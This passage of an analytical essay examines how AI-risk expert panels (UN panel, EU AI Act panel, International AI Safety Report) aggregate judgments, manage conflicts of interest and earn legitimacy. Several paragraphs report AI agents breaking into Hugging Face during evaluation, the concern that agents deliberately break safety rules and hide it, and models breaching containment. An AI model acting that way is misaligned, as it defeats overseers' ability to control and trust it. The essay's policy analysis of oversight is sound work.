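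The panel's members agree on sentences instead of averaging their estimates, and a small group can have much more influence over a sentence than over an average. If the panel published an average, four company employees who were each 10 percentage points too low would lower it by one point.

### "The minimum we all agree on"

The panel published its preliminary report on July 1, 2026. Co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, said it took about a month and a half to write. At the *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General*, she said that 40 scientists who have to agree don't drift towards the most alarming claim, and that the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result "the minimum we all agree on".

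If this is how the panel works, its pooling rule is close to taking the lowest estimate. Suppose the five experts who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50% have to agree on a sentence that begins "The chance is at least". All five will accept it only if the number is no higher than

$$\min(p_1, p_2, \dots, p_n)$$

which is 0.1%. The number would still be 0.1% if the other four all said 50%. Excluding the expert who said 0.1% would raise the agreed minimum tenfold, to 1%, while it would raise the panel's mean only from 15.2% to 19%. So a stake can matter far more on a panel that needs unanimity than on one that averages, at least when the person with the stake gives the lowest estimate. Requiring everyone's agreement does the same to reassuring claims, since the five could agree only that the chance is at most 50%.

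Ressa argued that this caution is a reason to take the report seriously, because if 40 people from 37 countries can all accept a warning, the danger is probably at least that large. This is a good argument as long as readers know that the warning is a minimum. A minister who took the report's tone as the panel's typical view would underestimate how worried many members are.

It is also unclear whether the panel required everyone's agreement. Tucker and colleagues quote the report's statement that "no member endorses every point". Taken literally, this means that every member disagrees with something in the report, so not everything in it can be a minimum that all members accept. The phrase may be a loosely worded disclaimer, but either way, readers don't know which findings all 40 members accepted and which ones some only tolerated.

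Rules of procedure could clear this up. When the General Assembly appointed the members, the British delegate urged them to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and manage differences of opinion, and to publish what they decided. The founding resolution covers none of this. Oweke says this is because governments did not agree on detailed principles, which left the co-chairs and vice-chairs to write the panel's rules. At the climate panel, a meeting of all member governments decides the rules. The UN panel doesn't seem to have published any rules since the appointments. Tucker and colleagues ask it to state what counts as consensus and what happens to minority positions.

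The panel discloses some disagreement. At the July briefing, co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, stressed that some researchers think AI has reached a plateau while others expect progress to continue at its current exponential rate, and that governments should prepare for either. Ressa noted that forecasts of AI's economic effects differ by an order of magnitude, and that the report therefore draws no confident conclusions about jobs or growth. Governments can learn from this where the field is divided, but not how the panel's own members are divided, which they would need to know to judge whether the panel's membership affected the result.

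Members first influence the report through the choice of topics. Tucker and colleagues point out that it emphasizes the newest AI systems and catastrophic risk most, and covers the everyday harms of existing systems in less depth. They don't doubt anyone's integrity, but they note that these priorities match the research of some of the panel's best-known members. The report has chapters on human rights, education, the economy and child safety, so the criticism is about emphasis. The panel could respond by publishing how it ranked the topics.

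Governments have less control over the AI panel's text than over the climate panel's summary, which they approve line by line. The UN doesn't review or approve the AI panel's findings, and the panel makes no policy recommendations. Bengio said that people who had watched the political wrangling over climate summaries had advised the panel to keep evidence separate from policy. The panel's support staff, or secretariat, is less separate from policy. According to Oweke, governments didn't want to put the secretariat in the UN's digital technologies office, which has its own policy agenda, but the head of that office now coordinates the secretariat. Tucker and colleagues want a clear barrier between the secretariat and the scientific work.

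### The September brief and the panel's donors

The panel can also publish shorter briefs, which go through less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. It released the first on September 21, 2026, as an unedited advance version. The brief covers that summer's break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), gives two interpretations of the break-in. The default is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The panel's "more insidious and grave concern" is that today's training may give agents their own goals, and that the agents may then break safety rules on purpose and hide it.

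The brief doesn't predict a severe loss of control, and it doesn't treat the uncertainty as a reason to think AI systems will stay controllable. This is close to what Stirling means by plural advice, though the press release doesn't give the number of members who favour each interpretation. The brief also describes the traditional model of safeguarding as "unravelling", which is strong language for a body that seeks middle ground. The incident may have changed members' minds, or a brief may need less agreement than a report. Outsiders can't tell which because the procedures aren't published.

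The panel's funding is also disputed. Tucker and colleagues list its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, and object that the report gives no amounts or conditions. The founding resolution also invites donations from private companies, provided the donations are public, so an AI company could help pay for the panel that assesses it.

Four days after the brief came out, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assesses, naming OpenAI and Anthropic in the headline. Donors with money in an AI company have an interest in the panel's conclusions, but such ties don't show that anyone influenced the text. Readers could better judge how serious the ties are if a panel published its members' declarations and the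 size of each donation.

### The EU panel's screen and quotas

The EU panel has the narrower job of advising the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Article 68 of the Act requires the panel's experts to be independent of any *provider*, meaning anyone who develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market or into service under their own name.

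In its *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025), the European Commission asked for a PhD or equivalent experience, "proven scientific impact", and expertise in at least one of eight areas, such as cyberattacks or the measurement of computing power. One area included forecasting AI's capabilities and risks, but candidates didn't have to show that their forecasts had been accurate. Scientific impact is also a doubtful guide to accuracy, since highly cited academics forecast no better than others in DellaVigna and Pope's study.

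The European Commission announced the 60 members on June 1, 2026, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the quotas. Each of the 27 EU countries, plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, should have between one and three members, if enough suitable people apply. People from elsewhere can hold at most 12 of the 60 seats.

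The European Commission's list of members shows that these limits affected who got a seat. Every country in the group except Liechtenstein has a member, and seven have the maximum of three: Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden. People from outside the group hold 11 seats, one short of their limit. A fourth strong candidate from Germany would normally have gone on the reserve list, with a weight of zero, while the only suitable candidate from a small country would almost certainly have got a seat.

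### What the EU's bar leaves open

An early draft of the regulation would have excluded people with any conflict of interest. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025) describes how the Commission narrowed the exclusion to people who are not independent of AI providers. Under the final rule, an expert can't have a job or contract with a provider that could affect their independence during the two-year term. The call for candidates applied the same test at the time of application.

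For other kinds of stake, the rules rely mainly on declarations, which the Commission publishes:

| Situation | Treatment under the EU rules |
|---|---|
| Works for an AI provider or has a contract with one | Barred |
| Left an AI company last year | No automatic bar; declares jobs from the past five years |
| Owns shares in an AI company | No automatic bar; declares current holdings above a threshold |
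| University received a company grant or free computing power | No automatic bar; declares support from the past five years |
| Spouse, parent or child works for an AI company | No automatic bar; declares relevant circumstances |
| Campaigns on AI for a charity | No automatic bar; declares the post, even if unpaid |

Miles Brundage left OpenAI in 2024 and is now a member. The European Medicines Agency's three-year rule would have kept him away from his former employer's products, but the body would have lost his recent inside knowledge.

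The rule on shares is harder to defend. An engineer could resign from an AI company, keep $1 million of its shares, and apply to the panel the next day, unless the Commission decided that the share agreement was itself a disqualifying contract. The panel would lose little knowledge by banning shares, since experts could sell them and join. The Commission can still reject a candidate who doesn't seem impartial, but that relies on its judgment of the person, which conflict rules normally try to avoid.

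In another respect the bar may be too broad. A provider doesn't have to be a company or charge money, so a university that releases a free language model might count as one, and all its professors would then be employees of a provider. The words "which could affect their independence" presumably keep the bar from excluding them. Most of the panel's members do work at universities.

The regulation also allows something like recusal. The Commission considers possible conflicts of interest when it assigns a task, so a member whose university takes money from one company could work on another company's models instead.

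### Thirty-one votes for an alert

The EU panel's strongest power is to send the AI Office a *qualified alert*, a formal warning that a model may pose a risk across the EU. Sending one requires a majority of all members, or 31 votes out of 60. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act or close the alert.

A majority vote works much like a median. Suppose each of the five experts would vote for an alert if they put the chance of a catastrophe above 2%. The three who said 5%, 20% and 50% vote yes, so it passes. The alert passes whenever the median is above 2%, however extreme the highest or lowest estimate is. The expert who said 0.1% could block a sentence that needs everyone's agreement, as the UN panel's do, but can't block this vote. Real members would disagree about both how large the risk is and how much risk justifies an alert, and a vote mixes the two disagreements.

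The regulation doesn't require the panel to publish a vote count or a minority statement with an alert. If it published neither, a 31 to 29 decision would look the same as a unanimous one. The panel could fix this in its rules of procedure, which must cover voting, including a *silence procedure*, in which a proposal passes unless members object by a deadline. Silence procedures favour whoever drafts the proposal, because busy members tend not to object. Adopting the rules takes a majority of members and the agreement of the secretariat, which the AI Office and the Commission's research centre run. The rules have to be public, but the Commission's page on the panel, updated on November 5, 2026, doesn't mention any.

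For most other work, the Commission consults the panel's chair and appoints one member as lead author and two as contributors. Advice from a panel of 60 may therefore start with three people whom the Commission chose and pays for the task. If so, the choice of those three could matter more than the national quotas.

The panel can also learn what companies know without giving them seats. If a third of the members agree, the lead author on a task can ask the AI Office to have the Commission request documents from a company. The office can refuse, and only the three members on the task can see the answers. After a special meeting on October 9 about AI systems that had escaped their developers' control, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the companies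 had to list every case in which a model had breached containment. Because of this power, the panel loses less information by barring company staff. The UN panel has no comparable power and its mandate is to synthesise existing research, so it has a stronger reason to include insiders.

### The Safety Report's chair and writers

The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report after hosting a summit on AI safety in 2023, and published principles and procedures for it in 2024. Bengio chaired the report. Kahl describes the chair as having authority over the report's scope and the choice of writers and senior advisers, far more control than a co-chair of the UN panel has.

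For the 2026 edition, more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to an advisory panel. These advisers commented on drafts but had no control over the text, so a government could argue against a finding but couldn't remove it. Reviewers from AI companies could also comment without controlling the text, much like the cancer agency's invited specialists. They could correct mistakes about how companies test their models, but they could also leave some mistakes unmentioned.

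The report handles disagreement by describing it. The January 2025 edition, for example, said that some experts think a loss of control over AI is implausible, some think it likely, and others think it a modest risk that deserves attention because it would be so severe. The report doesn't combine these views into a probability or count how many experts hold each one. A similar sentence about the five experts would cover everyone from 0.1% to 50%, but it would read the same if four of them had said 0.1%. This approach avoids the false precision of an average, but it leaves out the survey counts and separate reasons that Morgan and Stirling would want.

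The chair's choices matter a lot under this method because they determine which views the writers consider worth describing. Bengio has a public position. He told the UN briefing that he was agnostic about how soon AI might start to improve itself rapidly, but that his role was to warn that it could happen and that the world wasn't ready. The climate panel would balance such a view with other authors rather than treat it as a conflict of interest. The Safety Report's advisers and reviewers provide some balance, but the chair's team decides which comments to accept.

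### One expert on three bodies

Bengio also sits on the EU panel, so he has had a role in all three bodies. Kahl, who calls him one of the most distinguished computer scientists alive, asks whether anyone checks how these roles affect one another. In 2025 the British government gave notice of a £720,000 contract, without competition, for Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded. It chose Mila because the report's writers needed an employer and answered to Bengio as the report's chair. The government assessed the contract for conflicts of interest, as the law requires. When a member of the House of Lords asked it to publish the assessment or a summary, a minister replied that the law requires only confirmation that an assessment exists.

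Kahl also examines a British fund for AI safety research. Bengio sits on its advisory board, and the fund awarded up to £697,756 to LawZero, a non-profit he founded, for a project he leads. The government says the board has no part in choosing which projects get money. It didn't answer when asked what interests board members had declared or whether anyone had stepped aside. Kahl makes no allegation against Bengio, but objects that each institution checks its own decision and none has shown that it considered the others.

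The overlap also affects how much governments can learn from comparing the three bodies. Suppose each body's assessment has a typical error of 10 points. If the errors were independent, averaging all three assessments would reduce the typical error to 5.8. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, it would fall only to 9.3, and agreement between the bodies would be weak evidence that they were right. Most of a correlation that high would come from all three bodies reading the same research. One shared member couldn't produce it, and Bengio, the only person on both the UN and EU panels, has one vote in 60 on the EU panel. But he co-chairs one of the three bodies and has chaired another, so his influence on those two is much larger than a count of seats suggests.

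His last documented term as chair of the Safety Report ended on March 31, 2026, and Kahl found no renewal. Kahl wants each institution to consider an expert's other roles where they bear on the job it is giving them, but he doesn't propose a global supervisor for expert appointments. The EU's declaration form already provides much of this information, since it covers advisory posts, unpaid positions and research support over the past five years.

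## Where accuracy and legitimacy conflict

The most accurate rule for combining experts' judgments may be one that people refuse to accept. Weighting experts by test scores can give one expert all the weight, and few governments would accept a UN assessment in which 39 of the panel's 40 members had no influence. National quotas make a panel easier to accept but can keep a better candidate off it. A body therefore has to decide how much accuracy to give up for acceptance, and it needs to know what makes people accept expert advice.

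### Good advice that nobody uses

Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, studied how scientific advice reaches decision-makers in fields such as fisheries, water management and El Niño forecasting. They argue that users must see the advice as credible (scientifically sound), salient (relevant to a decision they face) and legitimate (produced by a fair process that considered their concerns). *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) argues that organisers should raise all three together. According to *Volcano alert level systems*, the 2003 article drew on more than 30 case studies.

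Advice that does too poorly on any one quality usually has little effect, even if it does well on the others. Members of the UN's biodiversity treaty largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment because it answered questions they weren't asking. Participants from developing countries questioned the climate panel's work in its early years because so few of its scientists came from those countries.

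When officials help set the questions, the answers become more relevant, but outsiders may suspect that politics shaped the science. Countries disagreed over how much to involve governments before the UN's AI panel was created. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted governments to have a loose link to the panel and a larger role in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence.

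Cash and colleagues measure success by whether advice influences decisions, and a panel can do that and still be wrong. They explain why an accurate panel may fail to influence decisions, but they don't specify how accurate a panel has to be.

### Knowing better and having the right to decide

In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2007) argues that expertise alone doesn't give anyone authority over others. He calls the assumption that it does the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know best, but the right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people never consent to their government, so Estlund requires a different justification, one that every reasonable point of view could accept, including some mistaken ones. Objections from people who are irrational or vicious don't count.

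Landa and Pevnick (2019) summarise the two standard objections to giving experts more political power. Reasonable people disagree about who the experts are, and even real experts may share a bias that cancels out their knowledge. Estlund calls the second objection the *demographic objection*.

In *Why Not Epistocracy?*, Estlund objects to John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. Education may improve judgment, but the educated might also be disproportionately rich, or racist, and so judge worse overall. A government could correct the group for race, class and gender, but not for biases that nobody can measure or that nobody has thought of. Estlund thinks people can reasonably reject the scheme because they suspect such biases, without having to prove them.

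An AI panel that meets every quota for region, gender and employer is open to the same suspicion, because its members might all share a fascination with technology that drew them into the field. Cooke's test questions would reveal any resulting bias only if it affected the answers that organisers can check.

The objection also threatens other arrangements, since any group might have an unknown bias. Estlund accepts that it equally blocks an argument for giving victims of injustice extra influence because of their special insight. The objection concerns who should rule, whereas most AI panels only advise. It therefore matters much more for a body whose risk limits can stop a company from releasing a model than for one whose scientific summaries a government can ignore.

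### When a fair procedure gets it badly wrong

Estlund partly supplies a good reply for people who put accuracy first, which is that fairness is not enough. If it were, a country could replace elections with coin flips, since everyone would equally have no influence on the result. A government could also pick one of its five experts' estimates at random. Every expert would have an equal chance, but one time in five the government would plan for a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, whatever the evidence.

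Estlund resolves the conflict by requiring a procedure that tends to get things right and that reasonable people can accept. His model is the jury trial, where a jailer should respect even a mistaken verdict because trials convict the guilty much more reliably than chance would. A democratic procedure only has to be the most accurate of those that people can reasonably accept. Cash and colleagues' theory leads to much the same advice for a different reason. If legitimacy is a threshold, a body gains little by going far beyond it and should put its remaining effort into accuracy.

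The jury comparison is weaker for catastrophic risk. A wrong verdict harms one defendant or a few victims, and an appeal court may correct it. A wrongly reassuring estimate of AI risk could harm everyone, including people in countries not represented on the panel, and nobody could appeal afterwards. Estlund says that wrong decisions bind people only within limits, and a procedure that needlessly left the public exposed to disaster could well exceed those limits.

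But this reply works only if somebody can show that another rule is more accurate. A test could show this for forecasts of the number of ransomware attacks next year. Neither test scores nor forecasting records have shown it for estimates of the chance of human extinction, so a government that overrides an accepted procedure for those estimates is relying on its own opinion of who is right.

### How an outsider can judge experts

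Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how someone who knows little about a subject can sensibly choose between two experts who disagree. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence, all of which can mislead:

| Evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| How well each expert argues and answers objections | A polished speaker can look better informed than a better scientist |
| How many other experts agree | They may all be repeating the same source |
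| Credentials and ratings by other experts | The people who award them may share the field's mistakes |
| Interests and biases | A whole field may share a bias, for example towards claims that attract funding |
| Past record | Outsiders need past answers that they can check for themselves |

Goldman uses probability theory to show when agreement is worth something. Let $H$ be the claim that AI agents will escape human control within ten years, and let $X$ and $Y$ stand for two experts endorsing it. A listener should multiply their odds on $H$ by

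$$\frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y\mid X, H)}{P(Y\mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

Suppose each expert would endorse the claim 80% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false. A minister who starts at 50% should move to 67% after one expert endorses the claim, and to 80% after a second endorses it independently. If the second expert is equally likely to follow the first whether the claim is true or false, the second endorsement adds no evidence and the minister should stay at 67%. So a minister who counts AI experts on each side also needs to know how they reached their views, which few panels report.

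Goldman thinks that experts' past records may be the best evidence of whom to trust. In 2000, only astronomers could tell whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. By checking predictions like this, ordinary people can find out which experts tend to be right. They can't check predictions of an AI catastrophe in time for it to help, so they have to rely on the other kinds of evidence. This is probably why arguments about AI panels so often concern who the members are and who pays them.

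### Experiments on trust

Researchers have tested how some of these signals affect people's trust. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* (Besley, McCright and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments, with 526 and 627 participants recruited online. The researchers told participants about a planned food study and randomly varied its partners, using all 15 combinations of a food company (Kellogg's), a university, a government agency and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. For *Public perceptions of federal science advisory boards depend on their composition* (2020), Drummond, Gray and colleagues described an advisory board for the US Environmental Protection Agency to 900 American adults. Depending on the group, 80%, 50% or 20% of the board's scientists came from industry and the rest from universities. For *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial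 conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility* (2011), Lacasse and Leo gave hospital clinicians a fictional drug study whose lead researcher either had no conflicts of interest or disclosed several.

| Study | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Besley and colleagues | The company joins | Perceived fairness falls by 0.92 and 0.73 points out of 7 |
| Besley and colleagues | The advocacy group joins | Perceived fairness rises by 0.41 and 0.27 points |
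| Drummond and colleagues | 80% academics instead of 80% industry scientists | Trust that advice is unbiased rises by 0.44 points out of 7 |
| Drummond and colleagues | Even split instead of 80% industry scientists | Trust that advice is unbiased rises by 0.28 points |
| Lacasse and Leo | The researcher discloses conflicts | Credibility falls by 31% |

In the experiment on trans fats, Kellogg's alone scored 3.64 for fairness. Adding three other partners raised the score to 4.56, but those three scored 5.29 without Kellogg's. So a panel that balances company staff with critics may still look less fair than one without company staff, even if the mixed panel is better informed.

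Drummond and colleagues' model implies that an academic majority raised trust in the board's impartiality by about 0.9 points among people two points more liberal than average on a seven-point scale, but not among people two points more conservative. A rule that excludes industry may therefore raise trust among only part of the public. This political divide may matter less for AI so far. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans' political views predicted their opinion of AI scientists much less than their opinion of climate scientists. But people also rated AI scientists lower, largely because they thought AI research was having unintended consequences, so an AI panel starts with less goodwill.

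The people in Drummond and colleagues' experiment judged boards that had not yet recommended anything. *Industry-Dominated Science Advisory Boards Are Perceived To Be Legitimate* (2020) reports an experiment in which people also saw what a board decided. They rated boards as more legitimate when the boards recommended stricter protection, and the mix of members had no effect. If people judge AI panels the same way, a panel can gain approval by sounding alarmed, and that approval is weak evidence of its accuracy.

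Disclosing conflicts of interest is a less reliable remedy than it seems. The review *Conflict of interest disclosure in biomedical research* warns that researchers may slant their work further to compensate for having disclosed a conflict, and that readers may trust the work more because of the disclosure or dismiss it altogether.

How persuasive people find agreement depends on who they think is agreeing. *Disagreeing on whether agreement is persuasive* describes an experiment on an expert group that supported the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law that divides the parties. When people knew nothing about the group, strong agreement persuaded them less than weak agreement because they assumed that most members were Democrats. Once they knew that half were Republicans, strong agreement persuaded them more. A panel on AI risk that reports a consensus should therefore say alongside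 it how its members differ.

Hiding dissent can also do lasting damage. In 1976 the US government vaccinated 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came, and the vaccine was found to be linked to a rare nerve disorder. Persuasion's *What Happens When the Scientists Disagree?* recounts that a later inquiry blamed overconfident scientists who had suppressed dissent to reach consensus, and that the affair shook trust in public health for years. We can't tell from this case alone how much of the damage came from hiding dissent and how much from the failed programme.

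There is less evidence about past accuracy. Seyd, Hamm and colleagues (2024), in *‘Follow the Science’*, surveyed about 1,500 people in Britain and 1,500 in the United States. About half of each sample chose between pairs of imaginary scientific advisers on COVID-19, and the other half chose between politicians. The advisers differed in eight ways, including the quality of their work, their honesty and their independence from politicians. Competence was central to trust, but seeming in touch with ordinary people also mattered. This suggests that a panel could gain support by showing that its members do well on tests. However, none of these experiments showed people a panel that gave most members zero weight, so we can't learn from them whether the public would accept Cooke's usual result.

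### How to bend each rule

Any rule that decides whose view counts gives somebody a reason to manipulate it.

Performance weighting is easiest to manipulate through the choice of test questions. Superforecasters did worse than AI specialists on AI benchmarks in the 2022 tournament, so an organiser who wanted to reduce the superforecasters' weight could fill the test with benchmark questions. An organiser who wanted a low estimate of AI risk could ask about disasters that might happen next year. Most won't happen, so the test would favour people who habitually give low probabilities.

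Even when all experts are weighted equally, an official can influence the result by redefining who counts as an expert. Requiring a record of work on catastrophic risk selects people who are mostly worried, while requiring a long academic career selects people who are slightly less worried than average. Both requirements sound reasonable, and Estlund's argument suggests that there is no definition everyone must accept.

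Conflict-of-interest rules let people remove opponents without answering their arguments, as the disputes over US vaccine and environmental committees showed. *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* reports experiments in which an alleged conflict of interest changed people's attitude to a scientist's claim, while allegations of sloppy work or poor education did not. Critics of an AI panel therefore have more to gain by attacking a member's funding than the member's competence.

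The experts themselves can distort the mean by exaggerating. On the panel of five, the honest mean is 15.2%, but the expert who believes 20% can raise it to 20% by answering 43.9%. If all five try to pull the mean towards their own beliefs, and each responds to what the others do, they end up with one expert answering 100% and four answering 0%. None of these answers is honest, and the mean is 20%.

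Exaggeration doesn't work on the median in this way, because the median ignores how extreme the outer answers are. An expert who wants the median as close as possible to their own belief can't do better than to answer honestly. The median only reduces the problem, though, because an expert near the middle who wants to alarm or reassure the public can still shift it by misreporting their belief.

### Fixing the rule before seeing the estimates

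An organiser who sees the estimates before choosing a rule can bias the result just by choosing among respectable rules. Suppose four pooling and exclusion rules are each right on average, with a typical error of 10 percentage points, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8 because they use mostly the same experts. An organiser who calculates all four and publishes the highest result will be about 4.6 points too high on average. With two rules, the bias is about 2.5 points. The organiser may sincerely believe the chosen rule is best, and readers who see only the published figure can't detect the bias.

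This bias disappears if the body chooses the rule beforehand and nobody can predict the result. In AI, the result is hard to keep unpredictable because many candidates have published their estimates. The body should therefore settle the screen, the conflict rules and the pooling rule before it has a list of candidates, and the people who write the rules should not pick the members. Cooke's rational consensus requires the same order.

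A fixed rule may also make people more willing to accept the result. Besley and colleagues cite research showing that people often accept decisions against their own interests if they think the procedure was fair. It is easier to think a rule is fair if it couldn't have been aimed at anyone.

A body that fixes its rules before an assessment can't adapt them during it. A conflict-of-interest rule that sounded sensible may exclude the only person who understands a new kind of attack. The body can still invite excluded people as witnesses, and it can change the rule for later assessments only.

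### A regulator with a risk limit

Several designs combine parts of these rules, and their value depends on what the body using them does. Suppose a regulator must hold back a new AI model if there is more than a 1% chance that criminals will use it within a year for a cyberattack costing over $1 billion. Two company employees say 0.2% and 0.4%, a campaigner says 6%, and four other experts say 0.7%, 0.9%, 1.5% and 3%. Based on those four experts' answers to test questions about past attacks, the one who said 0.7% gets 80% of the weight among them and the one who said 1.5% gets the other 20%.

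| Rule | Combined estimate | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all seven | 1.8% | Held back |
| Median of all seven | 0.9% | Released |
| Median without the company employees | 1.5% | Held back |
| Median without the campaigner | 0.8% | Released |
| Median of the four other experts | 1.2% | Held back |
| Performance-weighted mean of those four | 0.9% | Released |

If the regulator published this table without saying which row counts, the company and its critics would each have three arguments. The regulator needs to choose one headline rule in advance. It could let the company employees and the campaigner give evidence without a vote, and use the equally weighted median of the others' judgments. That rule would delay the model.

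*Information transfer and aggregation in an uninformed committee* (Plott and Llewellyn, 2015) gives some support for such witnesses. In its experiment, a committee of five voted on decisions that depended on a fact known only to two non-voting experts. The committee knew that the experts had opposing biases. The experts didn't tell the truth, but the committee decided much as if its members had known the fact. But those experts knew the answer, whereas witnesses on AI know only parts of it. The biases must also oppose each other, so two employees of rival AI companies would be a poor pair on any question where both companies want a low estimate.

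The median protects the regulator against exaggeration. On a panel of seven, one member who answers 7% brings the mean to 1% even if the other six answer zero, and they cannot offset this by answering less than zero. But the median also does not reflect how worried the most worried experts are, which matters when the possible loss is huge. The regulator could compensate by setting a lower limit, such as 0.5%, which is easier to defend than letting one person decide.

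The performance-weighted figure is more useful here as a check on the headline figure than as the headline itself. It can show that the decision is close, and the regulator could commit beforehand to testing the model further whenever the two figures fall on opposite sides of the limit. Making the performance-weighted figure the headline would, based on a short test, give one expert most of the say over a binding decision, and Estlund's objections are strongest in that situation.

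Publishing minority statements is risky for a regulator because a company may quote them in court. Committees often hide their disagreements for such reasons. Overcoming Bias' *Masking Expert Disagreement* quotes the philosopher John Beatty, who says one motive is to protect members' status as experts. But courts publish dissenting opinions, and their judgments are still binding. A regulator can likewise publish minority statements if its founding rules say that decisions rest on the headline figure.

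### A panel that writes a summary

A body like the UN panel or the International AI Safety Report doesn't have to decide whether a model is released. Its readers are governments with different laws and different tolerance for risk, so it should publish the whole table rather than a single headline figure. A government that sees estimates from 0.8% to 1.8% learns that the answer depends on whose judgments are counted, and can apply whichever rule best fits its own law. The body should still fix the list of rules in advance, so that it can't leave out results it dislikes.

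Performance weighting is also easier to accept in a summary than in a regulator's decision. An expert with zero weight in one row still appears in the others, and no company loses a product because of an expert's test score. Where there are no relevant seed questions, as with extinction, a summary can omit that row and give the reason, whereas a regulator must publish a headline estimate.

Minority statements also matter more here, because they provide the evidence at the top of Goldman's list. A reader who can't judge the technical claims can still see whether one side has answered the other's objections. The panel should print how many members support each statement and explain how it chose those members.

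A summary panel has less reason to exclude insiders, since its findings bind no one and readers can discount a chapter whose authors declare their interests. The experiments suggest that company co-authors would still reduce trust in it somewhat. The panel could limit this effect by giving them the same restricted role as the cancer agency's invited specialists. If governments also chose the questions at the start and then stayed out of the drafting, the summary would be more relevant to them without giving them control over its findings.
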